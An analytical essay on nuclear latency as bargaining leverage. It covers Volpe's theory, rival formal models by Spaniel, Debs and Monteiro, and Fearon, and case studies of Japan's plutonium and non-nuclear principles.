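Governments have offered to trade their nuclear programmes for concessions, though Saddam Hussein never did, and some got what they asked for. In 1975 the CIA reviewed several American allies that had tried this and predicted that more states would "exploit their threshold positions". Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, names the allies as Australia, Italy, Japan, South Korea and West Germany, and thinks the prediction held up. Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt, Libya, Iran and Saudi Arabia all later threatened to seek a bomb if the United States refused their demands.

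Volpe, a political scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, has written a dissertation, *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015), an article, *Atomic Leverage*, and a book, *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe 2023), on when such demands succeed. His starting point is that a state seeking a concession has to convince the other side both that it will move toward a bomb if refused and that it will stop if it gets the concession. This is a dilemma because every step toward a bomb makes the threat more believable and the promise less so.

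In the NPS Foundation interview *Tristan Volpe, PhD*, Volpe describes the leverage from nuclear latency as an upside-down U. A state has little leverage when it is far from a bomb or very close to one, and most when it is in between. He places the peak around the ability to make fissile material. His dissertation says instead that less technology brings greater rewards, because it considers only states that already have an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and their leverage falls as their technology advances.

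Volpe's definition of this kind of bargaining requires a state to link its nuclear future to a specific demand and to have a working plant. That excludes Argentina and Brazil, which had the technology but made no such threats. The dissertation's main list consists of Italy, West Germany, Japan, Pakistan, North Korea, Libya and Iran. Some of them wanted the technology for other reasons and began bargaining only when foreign pressure put their programmes at risk.

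### Why the threat suits a demand

Nuclear weapons are better at protecting what a state has than at getting it something new. A nuclear power that demands a province and threatens war would have to start the war itself if the other side refused, and few governments would believe that threat over anything less than a vital interest. A state that is expanding its enrichment plant only has to keep expanding it if its demand is refused. The government that received the demand then has what Volpe, borrowing a phrase from the study of bargaining, calls the "last clear chance" to avoid the bad outcome.

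That government has reasons to make concessions. A rival would lose some of its freedom to use force against a new nuclear-armed state, and a protector might be drawn into a local war on that state's behalf.

A state without a working plant has much less bargaining power, because others have time to stop it and fairly easy ways to do so. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, before either country could make material for a weapon. South Korea, which in 1975 had little more than contracts with France, cancelled them after the United States warned that the whole alliance was at risk.

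Volpe classes the threat from a state with a running plant as moderate or severe. The threat is moderate if the state can make fissile material but would still need considerable time to produce enough for a bomb. It is severe if the state already has that much material or could produce it quickly. Work on warheads or missiles makes the threat look worse at any stage.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let *r* be the chance that the state gets a bomb if the target of its demand refuses, *p* the chance that it gets one even if the target pays, and *D* the target's loss from a bomb. Refusing costs the target *rD* on average. Paying an amount *x* costs it *x* + *pD*, since some risk remains. The target is therefore better off paying as long as *x* is less than

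(*r* − *p*) × *D*.

| The state's position | *r* | *p* | Most the target will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No working plant | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08*D* |
| Newly able to make fissile material | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45*D* |
| Days from a bomb's worth of material | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15*D* |

The state with no plant makes the most reliable promise in the table, but it poses little danger, so the target has little reason to offer concessions. The most advanced state poses the greatest danger but gets only a third of what the middle one could, because the target expects it to build a bomb whether or not the target concedes anything.

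The peak comes from an assumption about *p*. From the first position to the second, *r* rises by 0.50 and *p* by only 0.13. From the second to the third, *r*, already high, rises by 0.35, while *p* jumps by 0.65. If the most advanced state could keep *p* at 0.15, the target would concede up to 0.80*D*, and leverage would keep growing all the way to the bomb. In this example, the curve turns down only if *p* in the third position exceeds 0.50. Few people would dispute that *r* rises with capability. The disagreement is over how fast *p* rises and whether it has to rise at all.

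Volpe also argues that an advanced state has to give up more to make a promise, which could produce a peak even if *p* stayed low. Suppose the state in the third position can bring *p* down to 0.15, but only by giving up equipment and political support that it values at 0.50*D*. If a concession is worth as much to the state as to the target, the state gains at most 0.30*D* from the deal. The state in the middle, which might give up only 0.05*D* to make its promise, could gain up to 0.40*D*. The target would then believe the advanced state's promise, but the state would have less reason to make it.

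The formula also leaves out that the target could attack the plants. If an attack would bring the target losses of 0.20*D* and leave a 30% chance of a bomb, its total expected loss would be 0.50*D*. It would then give up no more than 0.35*D* for a promise that still left a 15% risk. That limit would apply to both the middle state and the advanced one, so the advanced state would gain nothing from its extra progress.

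All these probabilities are the target's estimates, which may be wrong. Volpe counts North Korea's 1994 promise as a strong one. It got Pyongyang a deal, but Pyongyang later broke the promise by working on enrichment.

### How a state can make its promise believable

Making the promise believable is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one of them will later have reason to break it. Other kinds of threats raise the same problem. In *Goliath's Curse*, which Volpe cites, the political scientist Todd Sechser argues that weak states sometimes resist a much stronger one because they expect giving in would only bring more demands. War on the Rocks' *The Coercive Assurance Dilemma* (2025) features Reid Pauly, who wrote a book on the problem, *The Art of Coercion*, and argues that making a promise believable can be as hard as making a threat credible.

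A promise not to build is especially hard to believe with nuclear technology because the state has just spent months persuading everyone that it might build a bomb, and words alone will not undo that impression. Volpe says the state has to deter itself by making sure that breaking the promise would be slow, easy to detect and expensive. The obvious ways of doing this take away some of the capability that made others take the threat seriously.

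Inspections give up the least bargaining leverage. The state keeps its machines and material, but it loses much of its ability to advance in secret, and the inspectors' reports would also help an enemy choose what to bomb. Caps on the number of centrifuges or the level of enrichment give up more, because they lengthen breakout time and so make any later threat less urgent. A cap accepted early limits only future growth, while the same cap accepted late requires the state to remove working equipment.

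A state that ships its partly enriched uranium abroad may lose years of production in a few weeks, but it can make more if it keeps its centrifuges. Dismantling its enrichment plants is the most convincing signal that it won't build a weapon, but this leaves it with little to bargain with except what its scientists know.

These measures also leave the state less protected if the target cheats. Suppose the most advanced state in the example makes its promise believable by cutting its programme back to the middle position. If the target then stops making concessions, the state can threaten only a 60% chance of a bomb, down from 95%. The state therefore has reason to want concessions before it cuts much, while the target has reason to want the cuts first.

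Volpe proposes that adversaries exchange small steps, so that neither side risks much at once. Allies trust each other more and can settle with one large concession. He expects the order of steps to favour a state that has not yet produced a bomb's worth of material. The target may offer such a state large concessions for a freeze and close inspections, but it will want a more advanced state to dismantle something first.

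Some signals leave the machines in place and make the promise more expensive to break:

- The state can leave its plants above ground, where an enemy could bomb them if it raced for a weapon.
- It can depend on foreign fuel, trade or aid that others would cut off. Japan's large reactor industry gave its suppliers this power once the country had joined the NPT.
- It can bring in a third country to punish a breach. China looked suited to that role with North Korea, which relied on it for energy, but it reacted mildly to the nuclear test of 2006.
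- It can give people at home a stake in the deal, such as a legislative majority in a democracy or the elites who receive the benefits in a dictatorship.

A state could in principle keep its whole capability and still make its promise believable by accepting penalties for breaking it. Volpe accepts this, and notes that Japan expanded its nuclear capacity after making a firm promise not to build a bomb. But an advanced state needs stronger measures, because it could finish a bomb before a penalty took effect. It may also have buried its plants, as a state that fears attack is likely to do, and then it can no longer back its promise by leaving them open to attack.

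### Why an older programme is harder to trade away

Volpe also thinks leaders become less willing to trade away a nuclear programme as it grows, even if they don't particularly want a bomb. He bases this on path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make later changes harder.

Starting a nuclear programme takes a great deal of money and training, and nuclear weapons do not become obsolete as quickly as most arms, so a little more investment always seems worthwhile. Staff learn by running the equipment. The plants also depend on one another. Centrifuges, for instance, need a conversion plant to turn uranium powder into gas, and a country that has built one has more reason to build centrifuges. Officials plan around what they expect the programme to become, which helps to bring it about. Scientists come to rely on its budget, politicians gain influence by managing it, and military officers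 may expect a weapon at the end.

If this is right, a programme's original purpose matters a lot. A country that built its plants for electricity can keep its existing plans and still promise not to build nuclear weapons, but one whose programme had military aims from the start has to change direction, and the programme's supporters at home will resist that more strongly each year.

A simpler explanation for why a government close to a bomb refuses a deal is that it wanted the bomb all along and used the talks to gain time. Volpe admits that his theory falls short where this is true, since the state was never really offering restraint in exchange for anything. Several former American officials told him that North Korea had tried to have it both ways. He replies that this explanation fits Iran less well, and that even in North Korea powerful people may have acquired too large a stake in the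 programme for the leadership to give it up. Because both explanations predict the same refusal, only evidence from inside the government could show whether its leaders wanted a deal but could not get their own nuclear establishment to accept one.

### How well the episodes fit

The dissertation sorts eleven episodes by the severity of the threat and the strength of the promise.

| Threat | Strong promise | Weak promise |
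|---|---|---|
| Moderate | "Sweet spot": Italy in the 1960s, West Germany 1969, Japan 1972, North Korea 1994, Libya 2003 | "Impasse": Japan 1964, North Korea 1993, Iran 2005 |
| Severe | "Tough spot": Iran 2013 | "Resistance": North Korea 2006, Iran 2009 |

Volpe expects the state to win concessions in the sweet spot, and he expects talks to stall at an impasse. If the threat is severe but the promise is weak, he expects the state to face sanctions or other punishment. A deal is possible in the tough spot, but the state has to give up a lot to get it.

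The table is fairly good evidence that promises matter. North Korea moved from impasse to agreement within about a year, and Volpe attributes the change to a better promise. The evidence that promises become harder to make as capability grows is weaker, because it comes from three severe episodes in two countries, both US adversaries. Three of the five successes with a moderate threat involve US allies. Hostility could account for much of the difference, since a protector has reasons to trust an ally that are unrelated to the ally's nuclear capability.

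A promise's strength is also hard to measure without looking at how the other side responded. Volpe quotes the former American official Robert Einhorn, who wrote that what would deter a breakout is ultimately "a political judgment". If a scholar calls a promise strong partly because the target accepted it, the theory will seem to succeed more often than it should. This table also omits Pakistan, one of Volpe's seven main cases, which asked for more American military aid in return for restraint and later built a bomb. Any aid its restraint brought would count as a bargaining success for Pakistan but a bad deal for Washington.

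### Fuhrmann's reply

Fuhrmann took issue with Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* in an April 2025 article. He agrees that a latent state has to reassure others, and credits Volpe with drawing attention to this, but he thinks that being technologically closer to a bomb is better for deterrence, provided the state shows restraint.

Fuhrmann can hold both views because he judges restraint by leaders' decisions, so a country with very large plants can still count as restrained. Japan is his clearest example. In the worked example's terms, Japan has a high *r* and a low *p*, a combination that is unusual and expensive on Volpe's curve.

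Volpe would presumably answer that Japan made its promise before it built most of its capacity. A state that tries to reassure its enemies after coming close to a bomb is in a different position, as Fuhrmann seems to recognise. Two months before the attacks of June 2025, he called it "a tall order" for Tehran to convince American officials of its restraint while keeping its enrichment programme. He thought it would take strong measures, such as the surveillance in the 2015 agreement.

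The two scholars are also partly answering different questions. A state that wants a concession needs to promise to stop, but a state that relies on deterrence by delayed attack doesn't need to promise to stay non-nuclear forever. Such deterrence works better if the state scatters and hides its equipment so that some of it survives an invasion, whereas leaving the equipment exposed helps it win a concession. A government close to having a bomb could therefore deter an invasion but fail to win concessions for stopping.

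Existing tests don't settle the disagreement between Fuhrmann and Volpe. In a talk on his book *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann described how rival states' votes at the United Nations changed after one of them acquired enrichment or reprocessing technology. Their votes moved closer together if its programme was restrained and further apart if it was not. This is evidence that restraint matters, which Volpe also believes. But the test compares states with and without the technology, so it can't show whether a restrained state gains or loses by moving from its first working plant to within days of a bomb.

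A better test would compare restrained states at different levels of capability that made similar demands of similar opponents. It would also need a measure of their promises, such as the inspections and limits they had accepted, recorded without reference to the outcome. Volpe's theory predicts that the more advanced states would get less, or have to give up more for the same concession. If Fuhrmann's reply extends to concessions, the more advanced states should do at least as well as the others. Few cases would be available. Lodgaard, in a note on Fuhrmann's book, reports that thirteen countries got no further than laboratory quantities of fissile material, and ten reached the ability to make enough for a bomb without building one. Most of these countries never made a demand that would meet Volpe's definition.

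Records of the target's deliberations may be more useful. If officials rejected an advanced state's offer because they expected it to build a bomb even under thorough inspections, that would support Volpe. If they accepted the inspections as sufficient and made larger concessions because the state was so close to a bomb, that would support Fuhrmann. The Iranian agreements fit either account. Volpe puts the 2013 interim deal in the tough spot because Iran reached it only after years of sanctions and a political shift at home. Fuhrmann thinks Iran's latency helped make the 2015 agreement possible.

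## Whether a deal to stop short can last

A government that accepts concessions for not building a bomb still has scientists who know how to build one. It could take the concessions and build anyway, or come back later and ask for more. The political scientist William Spaniel once expected such problems to ruin any deal of this kind. In *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), he recalls seeing President Obama on television in 2009, urging Iran to accept concessions in exchange for ending its nuclear programme. Spaniel set out to prove that the offer was hopeless, since a strong rival has no reason to make concessions to a state without power, but he changed his mind after modelling the problem.

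### Why the buyer keeps paying

The seller is the state that could build a bomb, and the buyer is its rival. In each period they divide something they both want, such as territory or influence, with a total value of 1. The buyer offers the seller a share *x*. The seller can accept that share or build a bomb at a one-off cost *k*. A bomb improves its bargaining position, so from the next period on it gets a larger share, *w*. Both states weight the future by *δ*. If *δ* is 0.9, a gain in the next period is worth 90% as much as the same gain now.

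Leave aside for the moment the chance that the buyer attacks. A seller that takes *x* in every period gets *x*/(1 − *δ*) in total. If it takes *x* once and builds, it gets *x* − *k* + *δw*/(1 − *δ*). Staying non-nuclear is at least as good as building if

*x* ≥ *w* − (1 − *δ*)*k*/*δ*.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) uses a separate model of arming and war, and its condition for a lasting deal reduces to the same formula when the buyer cannot detect the work.

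Suppose, using invented numbers, that an armed seller would get 0.4, a seller with no nuclear option would get 0.2, and *δ* is 0.9. A *k* of 1 means that the bomb costs as much as everything the two states divide in one period.

| Cost of building, *k* | Smallest share that stops the seller from building | What the threat earns in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.372 | 0.172 |
| 0.5 | 0.344 | 0.144 |
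| 1 | 0.289 | 0.089 |
| 1.8 | 0.200 | nothing |
| 3 | 0.067 | nothing |

When *k* is 3, the seller would stay non-nuclear for as little as 0.067. It already gets 0.2 for other reasons, so the buyer can ignore the threat to build. When *k* is 1, the seller would build if it got only 0.2, so the buyer has to add 0.089 to stop it.

The buyer must add that amount in every period because the seller never loses the ability to build. If the buyer cut its offer back to 0.2, it would save 0.089 once, but the seller would then build. The buyer would be worse off by 0.111 in every later period, a loss worth 1 in total at the time of the cut, so it does better to keep the offer at 0.289. The seller has no reason to cheat either, because at 0.289 it gains nothing by accepting the offer and building anyway. Both states avoid wasting resources on a bomb, and at the lowest offer the seller will accept, the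 buyer keeps the whole saving.

A patient seller demands more, because it cares more about the larger share it could get later. In many repeated games, by contrast, patience makes cooperation easier. With *k* at 1, the seller's price rises from 0.289 to 0.390 if *δ* goes from 0.9 to 0.99. If *δ* is only 0.5, the seller won't build at all. Debs and Monteiro point out that a patient seller's demands can therefore become too high for a deal.

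### When the buyer doubts the seller's aims

The table also shows that the less a state must spend to build a bomb, the more it must be offered to stop. A state that has finished its enrichment plants has little left to spend, so on this formula it should have more leverage than a state just starting out. Volpe expects the reverse once a state gets close to a bomb, because its promise to stop becomes harder to believe. The two accounts differ because in the simple model the buyer knows exactly what the seller wants, and a seller that would stop for 0.344 does so however advanced its programme is.

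Suppose that some leaders want a bomb for prestige and value having one at an extra 0.3 per period. With *k* at 1, such a leader would stop only for 0.589. The buyer would then keep 0.411, less than the 0.6 it would keep if it faced an armed seller, so it won't pay that much. If it offers 0.289, the leader takes the money and builds the bomb.

The buyer might still make the offer, since the seller may be ordinary and keep its word. If the buyer's only alternative is to offer 0.2 and let either kind of leader build, it should pay unless it thinks the chance of a determined leader is above 91%. That limit falls to 71% when *k* is 0.5 and to 31% when *k* is 0.25. When building is cheaper, the buyer pays more and gains less if the deal works, so it needs to be more confident that the seller is ordinary.

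If the buyer also reads an advanced programme as a sign that its leaders want a bomb, it will doubt the seller most in the cases where the deal can tolerate the least doubt, which brings back the problem of the promise. These limits also understate how sure the buyer must be, because they assume that it loses only one period's payment before it discovers the bomb. A government that paid several years in advance, or took years to notice a secret plant, would need to be much surer of the seller.

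### Striking first

The buyer can also attack. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains preventive war as a commitment problem, and his explanation doesn't require either side to be mistaken or unusually aggressive. He considers a rising state whose chance of winning a war will go up from *p*₁ now to *p*₂ in the next period. Once it is stronger it will demand more, and it has no way to bind itself not to. If war would cost the declining state *c*, that state does better by attacking now whenever

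*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning will rise from 20% to 50%, *c* is 2 and *δ* is again 0.9. The left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.02, so the declining state attacks. The rising state could try to prevent this by giving up everything in the current period, but it would still demand 0.7 in every later one, so the declining state would get 3.7 in total from peace and 6 from war.

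Fearon stresses that a declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. He doubts that this explains many wars by itself, and thinks it more often combines with other causes to make war more likely. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang 2022) found that players in a laboratory bargaining game fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller.

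Unlike the rising state in Fearon's example, which becomes stronger whatever it does, a state considering a bomb has a choice. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to limit its own strength if this will save it from attack. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why states don't do this more often, and mentions demilitarised zones and abandoned arms programmes as examples. A deal to stop short of a bomb is a limit of the same kind, except that the state gets something in return for accepting it.

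A state that offers to stop short of a bomb may get nothing in return if its rival can see what it is doing. In *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, the main theoretical chapter of his book, Spaniel finds that when the threat of preventive war is credible, the state doesn't build and its rival concedes nothing. The rival makes concessions only when it would not attack and building is cheap enough to be worthwhile for the state. So a state can be close to a bomb and sincere about stopping but still have no leverage, because both sides know its rival would rather bomb its nuclear facilities than make concessions.

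### When the buyer cannot see the programme

A buyer that can't tell whether the seller is building has a harder decision. Debs and Monteiro assume that the buyer gets a warning with some probability whenever the seller starts. If warnings are reliable enough, the seller expects to be caught and attacked, so it doesn't start. In the running example, a seller with a *k* of 1 is deterred once the chance of a warning reaches about 44%. When *k* is 0.5, the chance has to reach 72%.

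Below those levels, an arrangement in which the seller never builds and the buyer never attacks is stable only if the buyer pays. Otherwise, the seller would build if the buyer never attacked, and the buyer would attack if the seller always built, so each does so some of the time. Suppose the buyer gets no warnings, and a strike lowers its payoff by 0.5 and keeps the seller from building for the next five periods. By Debs and Monteiro's equations, a seller with a *k* of 1 builds about 13% of the time when it has the chance, and the buyer attacks about 44% of the time. Because the buyer can't tell when the seller is building, about seven in eight attacks hit a seller that is building nothing, which Debs and Monteiro call "mistaken" wars.

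A deal would spare both states this. If the buyer relies on strikes, it averages 0.693 per period after counting their cost and the need to repeat them. If it pays the seller 0.289 instead, it keeps 0.711. But if *k* is only 0.5, the seller's bomb is cheaper and its threat to build is stronger, so a deal would leave the buyer with only 0.656. The buyer then prefers to rely on strikes, and the seller averages 0.2, less than the 0.289 it is paid when *k* is higher.

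This means leverage has a peak even if no one doubts the seller's motives. In the example, the seller does best when *k* is a little below 1. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) makes the general point that the cost of building has to be low enough for the seller to bear but high enough that it would prefer not to build. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a 2016 talk at Stanford, Spaniel said that a state can therefore benefit from making its own nuclear option more expensive.

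The effectiveness of a strike matters as much as the cost of building. If each strike stopped the seller from building for ten periods instead of five, the buyer would average 0.727 from striking and would no longer make concessions even to the seller whose *k* is 1. Debs and Monteiro observe that concessions make war more attractive, because a successful strike lets the buyer stop making them for a while. A seller that scatters its plants so that bombing delays it less can hold out for larger concessions.

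Inspections are one way to make building a bomb more expensive. Spaniel argues that the most likely places to build one are also the cheapest, so once inspectors are watching them, a cheating state has to build somewhere more expensive. For Debs and Monteiro, inspections matter mainly because they give better warning of an attempt to build. Either effect can prevent a war, but the first is better for the seller. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 1 makes a deal possible again, whereas if the warning is good enough to catch most attempts, the buyer no longer has to offer anything. A seller may therefore welcome some inspections but resist very effective ones.

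Spaniel also disagreed with Debs and Monteiro about whether uncertainty caused the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Spaniel points out that Saddam Hussein stopped obstructing inspectors in mid-February, when a build-up of 100,000 American troops in Kuwait had shown that Washington was serious. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, later described Iraqi officials as "almost frantic" in handing over material. Spaniel argues that Washington would have used that opening to negotiate if it had merely lacked information, but it invaded the following month.

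Debs and Monteiro reply that Blix wrote this later, in a memoir, and that his reports to the UN remained ambiguous until the war began. They add that even if American officials had known that Iraq had no weapons programme in March 2003, they might still have attacked because they doubted they would catch a later one in time. The first point is a fair objection to Spaniel's evidence. If the second is right, the war depended on what Iraq could promise about future years, which is closer to Fearon's commitment problem than to a simple lack of information.

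### Early deals and late ones

In these models a seller that pays *k* has a bomb by the next period, but real programmes take years and progress unevenly. The political scientists Bas and Coe model this with one state working on a bomb and a rival that sees its progress only imperfectly. Without a deal, the rival watches and waits, and attacks when a bomb seems imminent. Sometimes it waits too long and is surprised by a bomb, or attacks a programme that was further behind than it thought.

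Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria don't fit this pattern neatly, because neither country could yet make material for a weapon. They fit better if "imminent" means the last good chance to destroy a site, which may come well before the country has a bomb.

In a later article, Bas and Coe used the same approach to ask when deals happen. They conclude that a deal is possible only if there would otherwise be a costly conflict. A deal is most likely when the programme is rudimentary or when the rival believes the programme is close to success, and least likely in between. A late deal gives the state more, but the rival would answer a breach with immediate conflict and not just sanctions. They report that the historical record of deals supports these predictions.

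This looks like the opposite of Volpe's curve, which puts the most leverage in the middle. Part of the difference may come from where they draw the lines, because a state that has just learned to make fissile material is in the middle for Volpe but could count as close to success for Bas and Coe. They still disagree about what happens after that. Volpe expects a more advanced state's promise to be weaker, but for Bas and Coe the rival's readiness to attack makes up for this, so the rival can offer generous terms and still expect the state to comply.

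In their model, an early offer may also fail even if both sides are sincere, because a state that expects better terms later will refuse and keep working. The buyer would like to announce that it will never offer more, but the state knows that the buyer will want to offer more once a bomb is close.

### Whether the buyer will keep its word

The state that agrees to stop short also takes a risk, because the other side may stop providing what it promised. A new government can leave a deal that its predecessor made, a possibility the models omit because they treat each state as a single decision-maker whose aims never change. The United States made the 2015 agreement with Iran under one president and left it under the next. Its 1994 agreement with North Korea also collapsed under a later administration, though by then North Korea had been working on enrichment.

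Suppose the seller keeps its plants, so it can still build a bomb if the buyer breaks the deal. With *k* at 1, a seller that fully trusts the buyer will stop short in return for a share of 0.289. If it sees a 10% chance in each period that a new government will cut its share back to 0.2, it needs 0.299, because it may have to pay for the bomb anyway. If the chance is 25%, it needs 0.319. The buyer would then keep 0.681 even while the deal lasted, less than the 0.693 it could average from strikes. So a buyer with a reputation for leaving its agreements has to offer a larger share in each new one, and if sellers distrust it enough, it can't get a deal worth having.

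The seller is in more danger if it expects to lose the ability to build. Spaniel explains that the buyer may sincerely promise to keep making concessions, but will have no reason to once the seller can no longer build. A similar problem arises if the buyer can't credibly threaten an attack now but will be able to later. Spaniel calls this a "window of opportunity" in another chapter of his book, *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*. The state has to build while it safely can, because later it will get nothing for holding back. He applies the idea to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949. The Second World War had left the United States too exhausted to start another war, but Soviet leaders could not count on that lasting.

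Dismantling can put a seller in the same position. If the seller dismantles enough plants to raise *k* from 1 to 3, the buyer can cut the seller's share from 0.289 to 0.2 without consequence. To protect itself, the seller would need to receive the difference in advance, as a lump sum worth about 0.89.

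## Leverage over a protector: Japan, West Germany and South Korea

States sometimes use nuclear restraint to win concessions from a protector rather than a rival. An American ally can hint at building a bomb with much less fear of an air strike than an enemy of the United States. It seldom makes an open threat, but develops nuclear technology, lets its officials speculate publicly about its nuclear future, and asks for troops, a firmer promise of defence or more technology. Fuhrmann counts this as deterrence by proliferation because the ally threatens only to acquire a bomb.

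The protector can respond by threatening to cut off nuclear fuel and loans, or to stop defending the ally. The second threat can work even though an abandoned ally has more reason to build a bomb, because the ally would have neither a weapon nor a protector until the bomb was ready. A country that needs five years to build one can hardly take that risk, but a country that needs six months might. Plants for making fissile material shorten that time, so they make the ally's own threat more believable and leave the ally less vulnerable to the protector's response.

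### Why a protector objects

The United States has opposed nearly all new nuclear arsenals, including those of its friends. *Playing With Proliferation* (Volpe 2024) traces this partly to a fear of being dragged into war. Officials in the Kennedy administration worried that a nuclear-armed West Germany would push harder for reunification and start a crisis with the Soviet Union. They also worried that Bonn might feel it had to fire first in such a crisis, because its arsenal would be small and easy to destroy.

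Washington also found it hard to make exceptions. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, several other governments considered building a bomb or began work on one. American officials concluded that each new nuclear state would encourage others, and they worked with Moscow on the NPT.

Eisenhower, by contrast, thought in the 1950s that West Germany's potential to build a bomb helped keep the Soviet Union in check. So an ally that hinted at building a bomb would have had less leverage over him than over Kennedy, even with the same technical ability.

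### Japan and the return of Okinawa

The United States had governed Okinawa since 1945 and kept large military bases there. Japan wanted the island back, along with stronger American defence commitments. In the early 1960s, Japan had given money and political independence to the people building its civil nuclear industry, which planned to separate plutonium.

By 1965 American officials had concluded that Japan's leaders were unlikely to use this work to build a bomb soon. But they worried about later years, when the alliance might be weaker or China more dangerous, and they wanted Japan to join the NPT. According to Volpe, Japanese leaders encouraged this worry by hinting that they wanted to keep the option open. He argues that these hints helped Japan obtain firmer defence commitments and the return of Okinawa.

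In 1967 Japanese Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, under which Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. President Nixon agreed in November 1969 to return Okinawa, and Japan signed the NPT three months later. The United States returned the island, its main concession to Japan, in 1972, but Japan was not legally bound by the treaty until it ratified it in 1976.

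The sequence fits Volpe's account, but Nixon had other reasons to return the island. American rule was unpopular in Okinawa and Japan, and from 1970 either Japan or the United States could end their security treaty with a year's notice. If Nixon had refused, the United States might have lost its bases. Nuclear worries probably added to the pressure, but we can't tell how much from the order of events. Stronger evidence would be a record of American officials offering better terms on Okinawa specifically to get Japan's signature.

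The case also fits Volpe's theory less neatly than his table of episodes suggests, because the theory calls for a working plant. In the 1960s Japan had only laboratory work and plans, and its first large reprocessing plant, at Tokai, did not start operating until 1977. Washington was reacting to what it expected a rich, technically advanced country to be able to do in a few years.

### The dispute over Tokai

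Japan built the Tokai reprocessing plant with French engineering. Much of the fuel it was to process came from the United States, and Japan needed American consent to reprocess it. In 1974, India had tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor. In April 1977, with the Tokai plant almost ready, President Carter indefinitely postponed commercial reprocessing in the United States and urged other countries to hold back too.

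Japanese officials answered that their country had little fuel of its own and had just ratified the NPT. In September the two governments agreed that Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of spent fuel over two years. In return, Japan postponed a plant for converting the plutonium into a form suitable for fuel. Washington renewed the permission several times, and a 1988 agreement gave Japan advance consent for thirty years.

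A little American anxiety about a Japanese bomb had been useful when Japan wanted Okinawa back and better protection, but the same anxiety was the main obstacle when it wanted permission to separate plutonium. Hinting at a bomb would have strengthened Carter's case for refusing, and Japan did better by pointing to its restraint. An ally that wants both protection and technology has to be careful, because a hint that helps with one request can ruin the other.

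### The plutonium Japan holds now

Japan had about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). About 9.9 tonnes were in Japan, 21.7 in Britain and 12.8 in France. The stock in Japan alone is more than 1,200 times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium.

Japan separated no plutonium in 2025 and used none in its reactors. Its domestic stock still grew by 1.3 tonnes, because a French plant turned that much Japanese-owned plutonium into fuel and shipped it to the Takahama power station. Most of the rest of the domestic stock is at reprocessing and fuel-making plants, largely as a powder that also contains uranium. Weapon builders would have to extract the plutonium and turn it into metal. About two-thirds of the plutonium is fissile isotopes, a lower share than weapon designers prefer.

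No other country without nuclear weapons reports anything close to this. The Cabinet Office compares Japan with eight other countries that follow the same reporting guidelines. Of the three that have no nuclear weapons, Germany reported none at the end of 2024, Belgium less than 50 kilograms and Switzerland less than 2.

Japan has less leverage than the size of its plutonium stock suggests, though. It needs only a few kilograms to threaten to build a first bomb, and having enough for another thousand adds little to the threat. More than three-quarters of the plutonium is also in Britain and France, which could refuse to send it if they thought Japan was about to arm. The plutonium held abroad may do more to make Japan's promise not to build weapons credible than to strengthen its threat to build them.

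### Is it mainly energy policy?

Japan's official reasons for reprocessing are civilian. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy* says that reusing uranium and plutonium makes better use of resources and reduces the volume and radiotoxicity of high-level waste. These reasons are at least partly sincere. Japanese planners wanted to recycle fuel in the 1950s, before China had tested a bomb, and Japan had an obvious reason to try because it imports most of its energy. Japan also accepts inspections of all its nuclear material. The IAEA found no sign that Japan had diverted any in 2025, or that it had undeclared material or activities.

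Some officials nevertheless saw a second use for the plants. A Foreign Ministry planning paper of 1969 advised keeping the economic and technical ability to make nuclear weapons whether or not Japan joined the NPT. More recently, Fuhrmann reports, former defence minister Satoshi Morimoto said Japan's nuclear latency has "very great defensive deterrent functions".

The energy policy has also produced weak results, since Japan holds tonnes of plutonium and used none of it in 2025. Volpe's idea of path dependence offers a simpler explanation for this than a secret interest in weapons. Utilities, scientists and officials have built careers and budgets around recycling, and stopping would leave them with waste and unfinished plans. Japan also keeps most of its plutonium in Europe, which a government secretly interested in weapons would be unlikely to do.

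On this evidence, Japan's decision to build its plants is better explained by energy policy than by a wish for leverage, though some leaders then found the leverage useful. Being a by-product does not weaken the leverage, because Washington worried about what a future Japanese government might do with the plants, whatever their original purpose. The civilian purpose also makes Japan's promise of restraint easier to believe.

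### Japan's second audience

China and North Korea also pay attention to Japan's nuclear capacity. As vice-president, Joe Biden told the Chinese leader Xi Jinping that Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight" if Beijing did not help to restrain North Korea. This was an exaggeration even by the shortest estimates. Biden's use of latency was also unusual, because the protector made the threat on its ally's behalf. Fuhrmann cites the remark as an attempt to influence China but does not show that it changed Chinese policy.

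The Japanese government has become less clear about its non-nuclear policy. In October 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that Japan continued to uphold the three principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about their wording in its security documents. Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, adds that Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi had repeatedly called for a debate on nuclear policy "without taboo".

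A more specific proposal followed in November. According to Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026), the government was considering keeping the principles but adding an exception to let nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency. It planned to decide before revising the documents at the end of the year. The idea comes from a 2010 statement by Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister, that if Japan's security depended on a port call by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons, the government of the day would have to decide and explain itself to the public.

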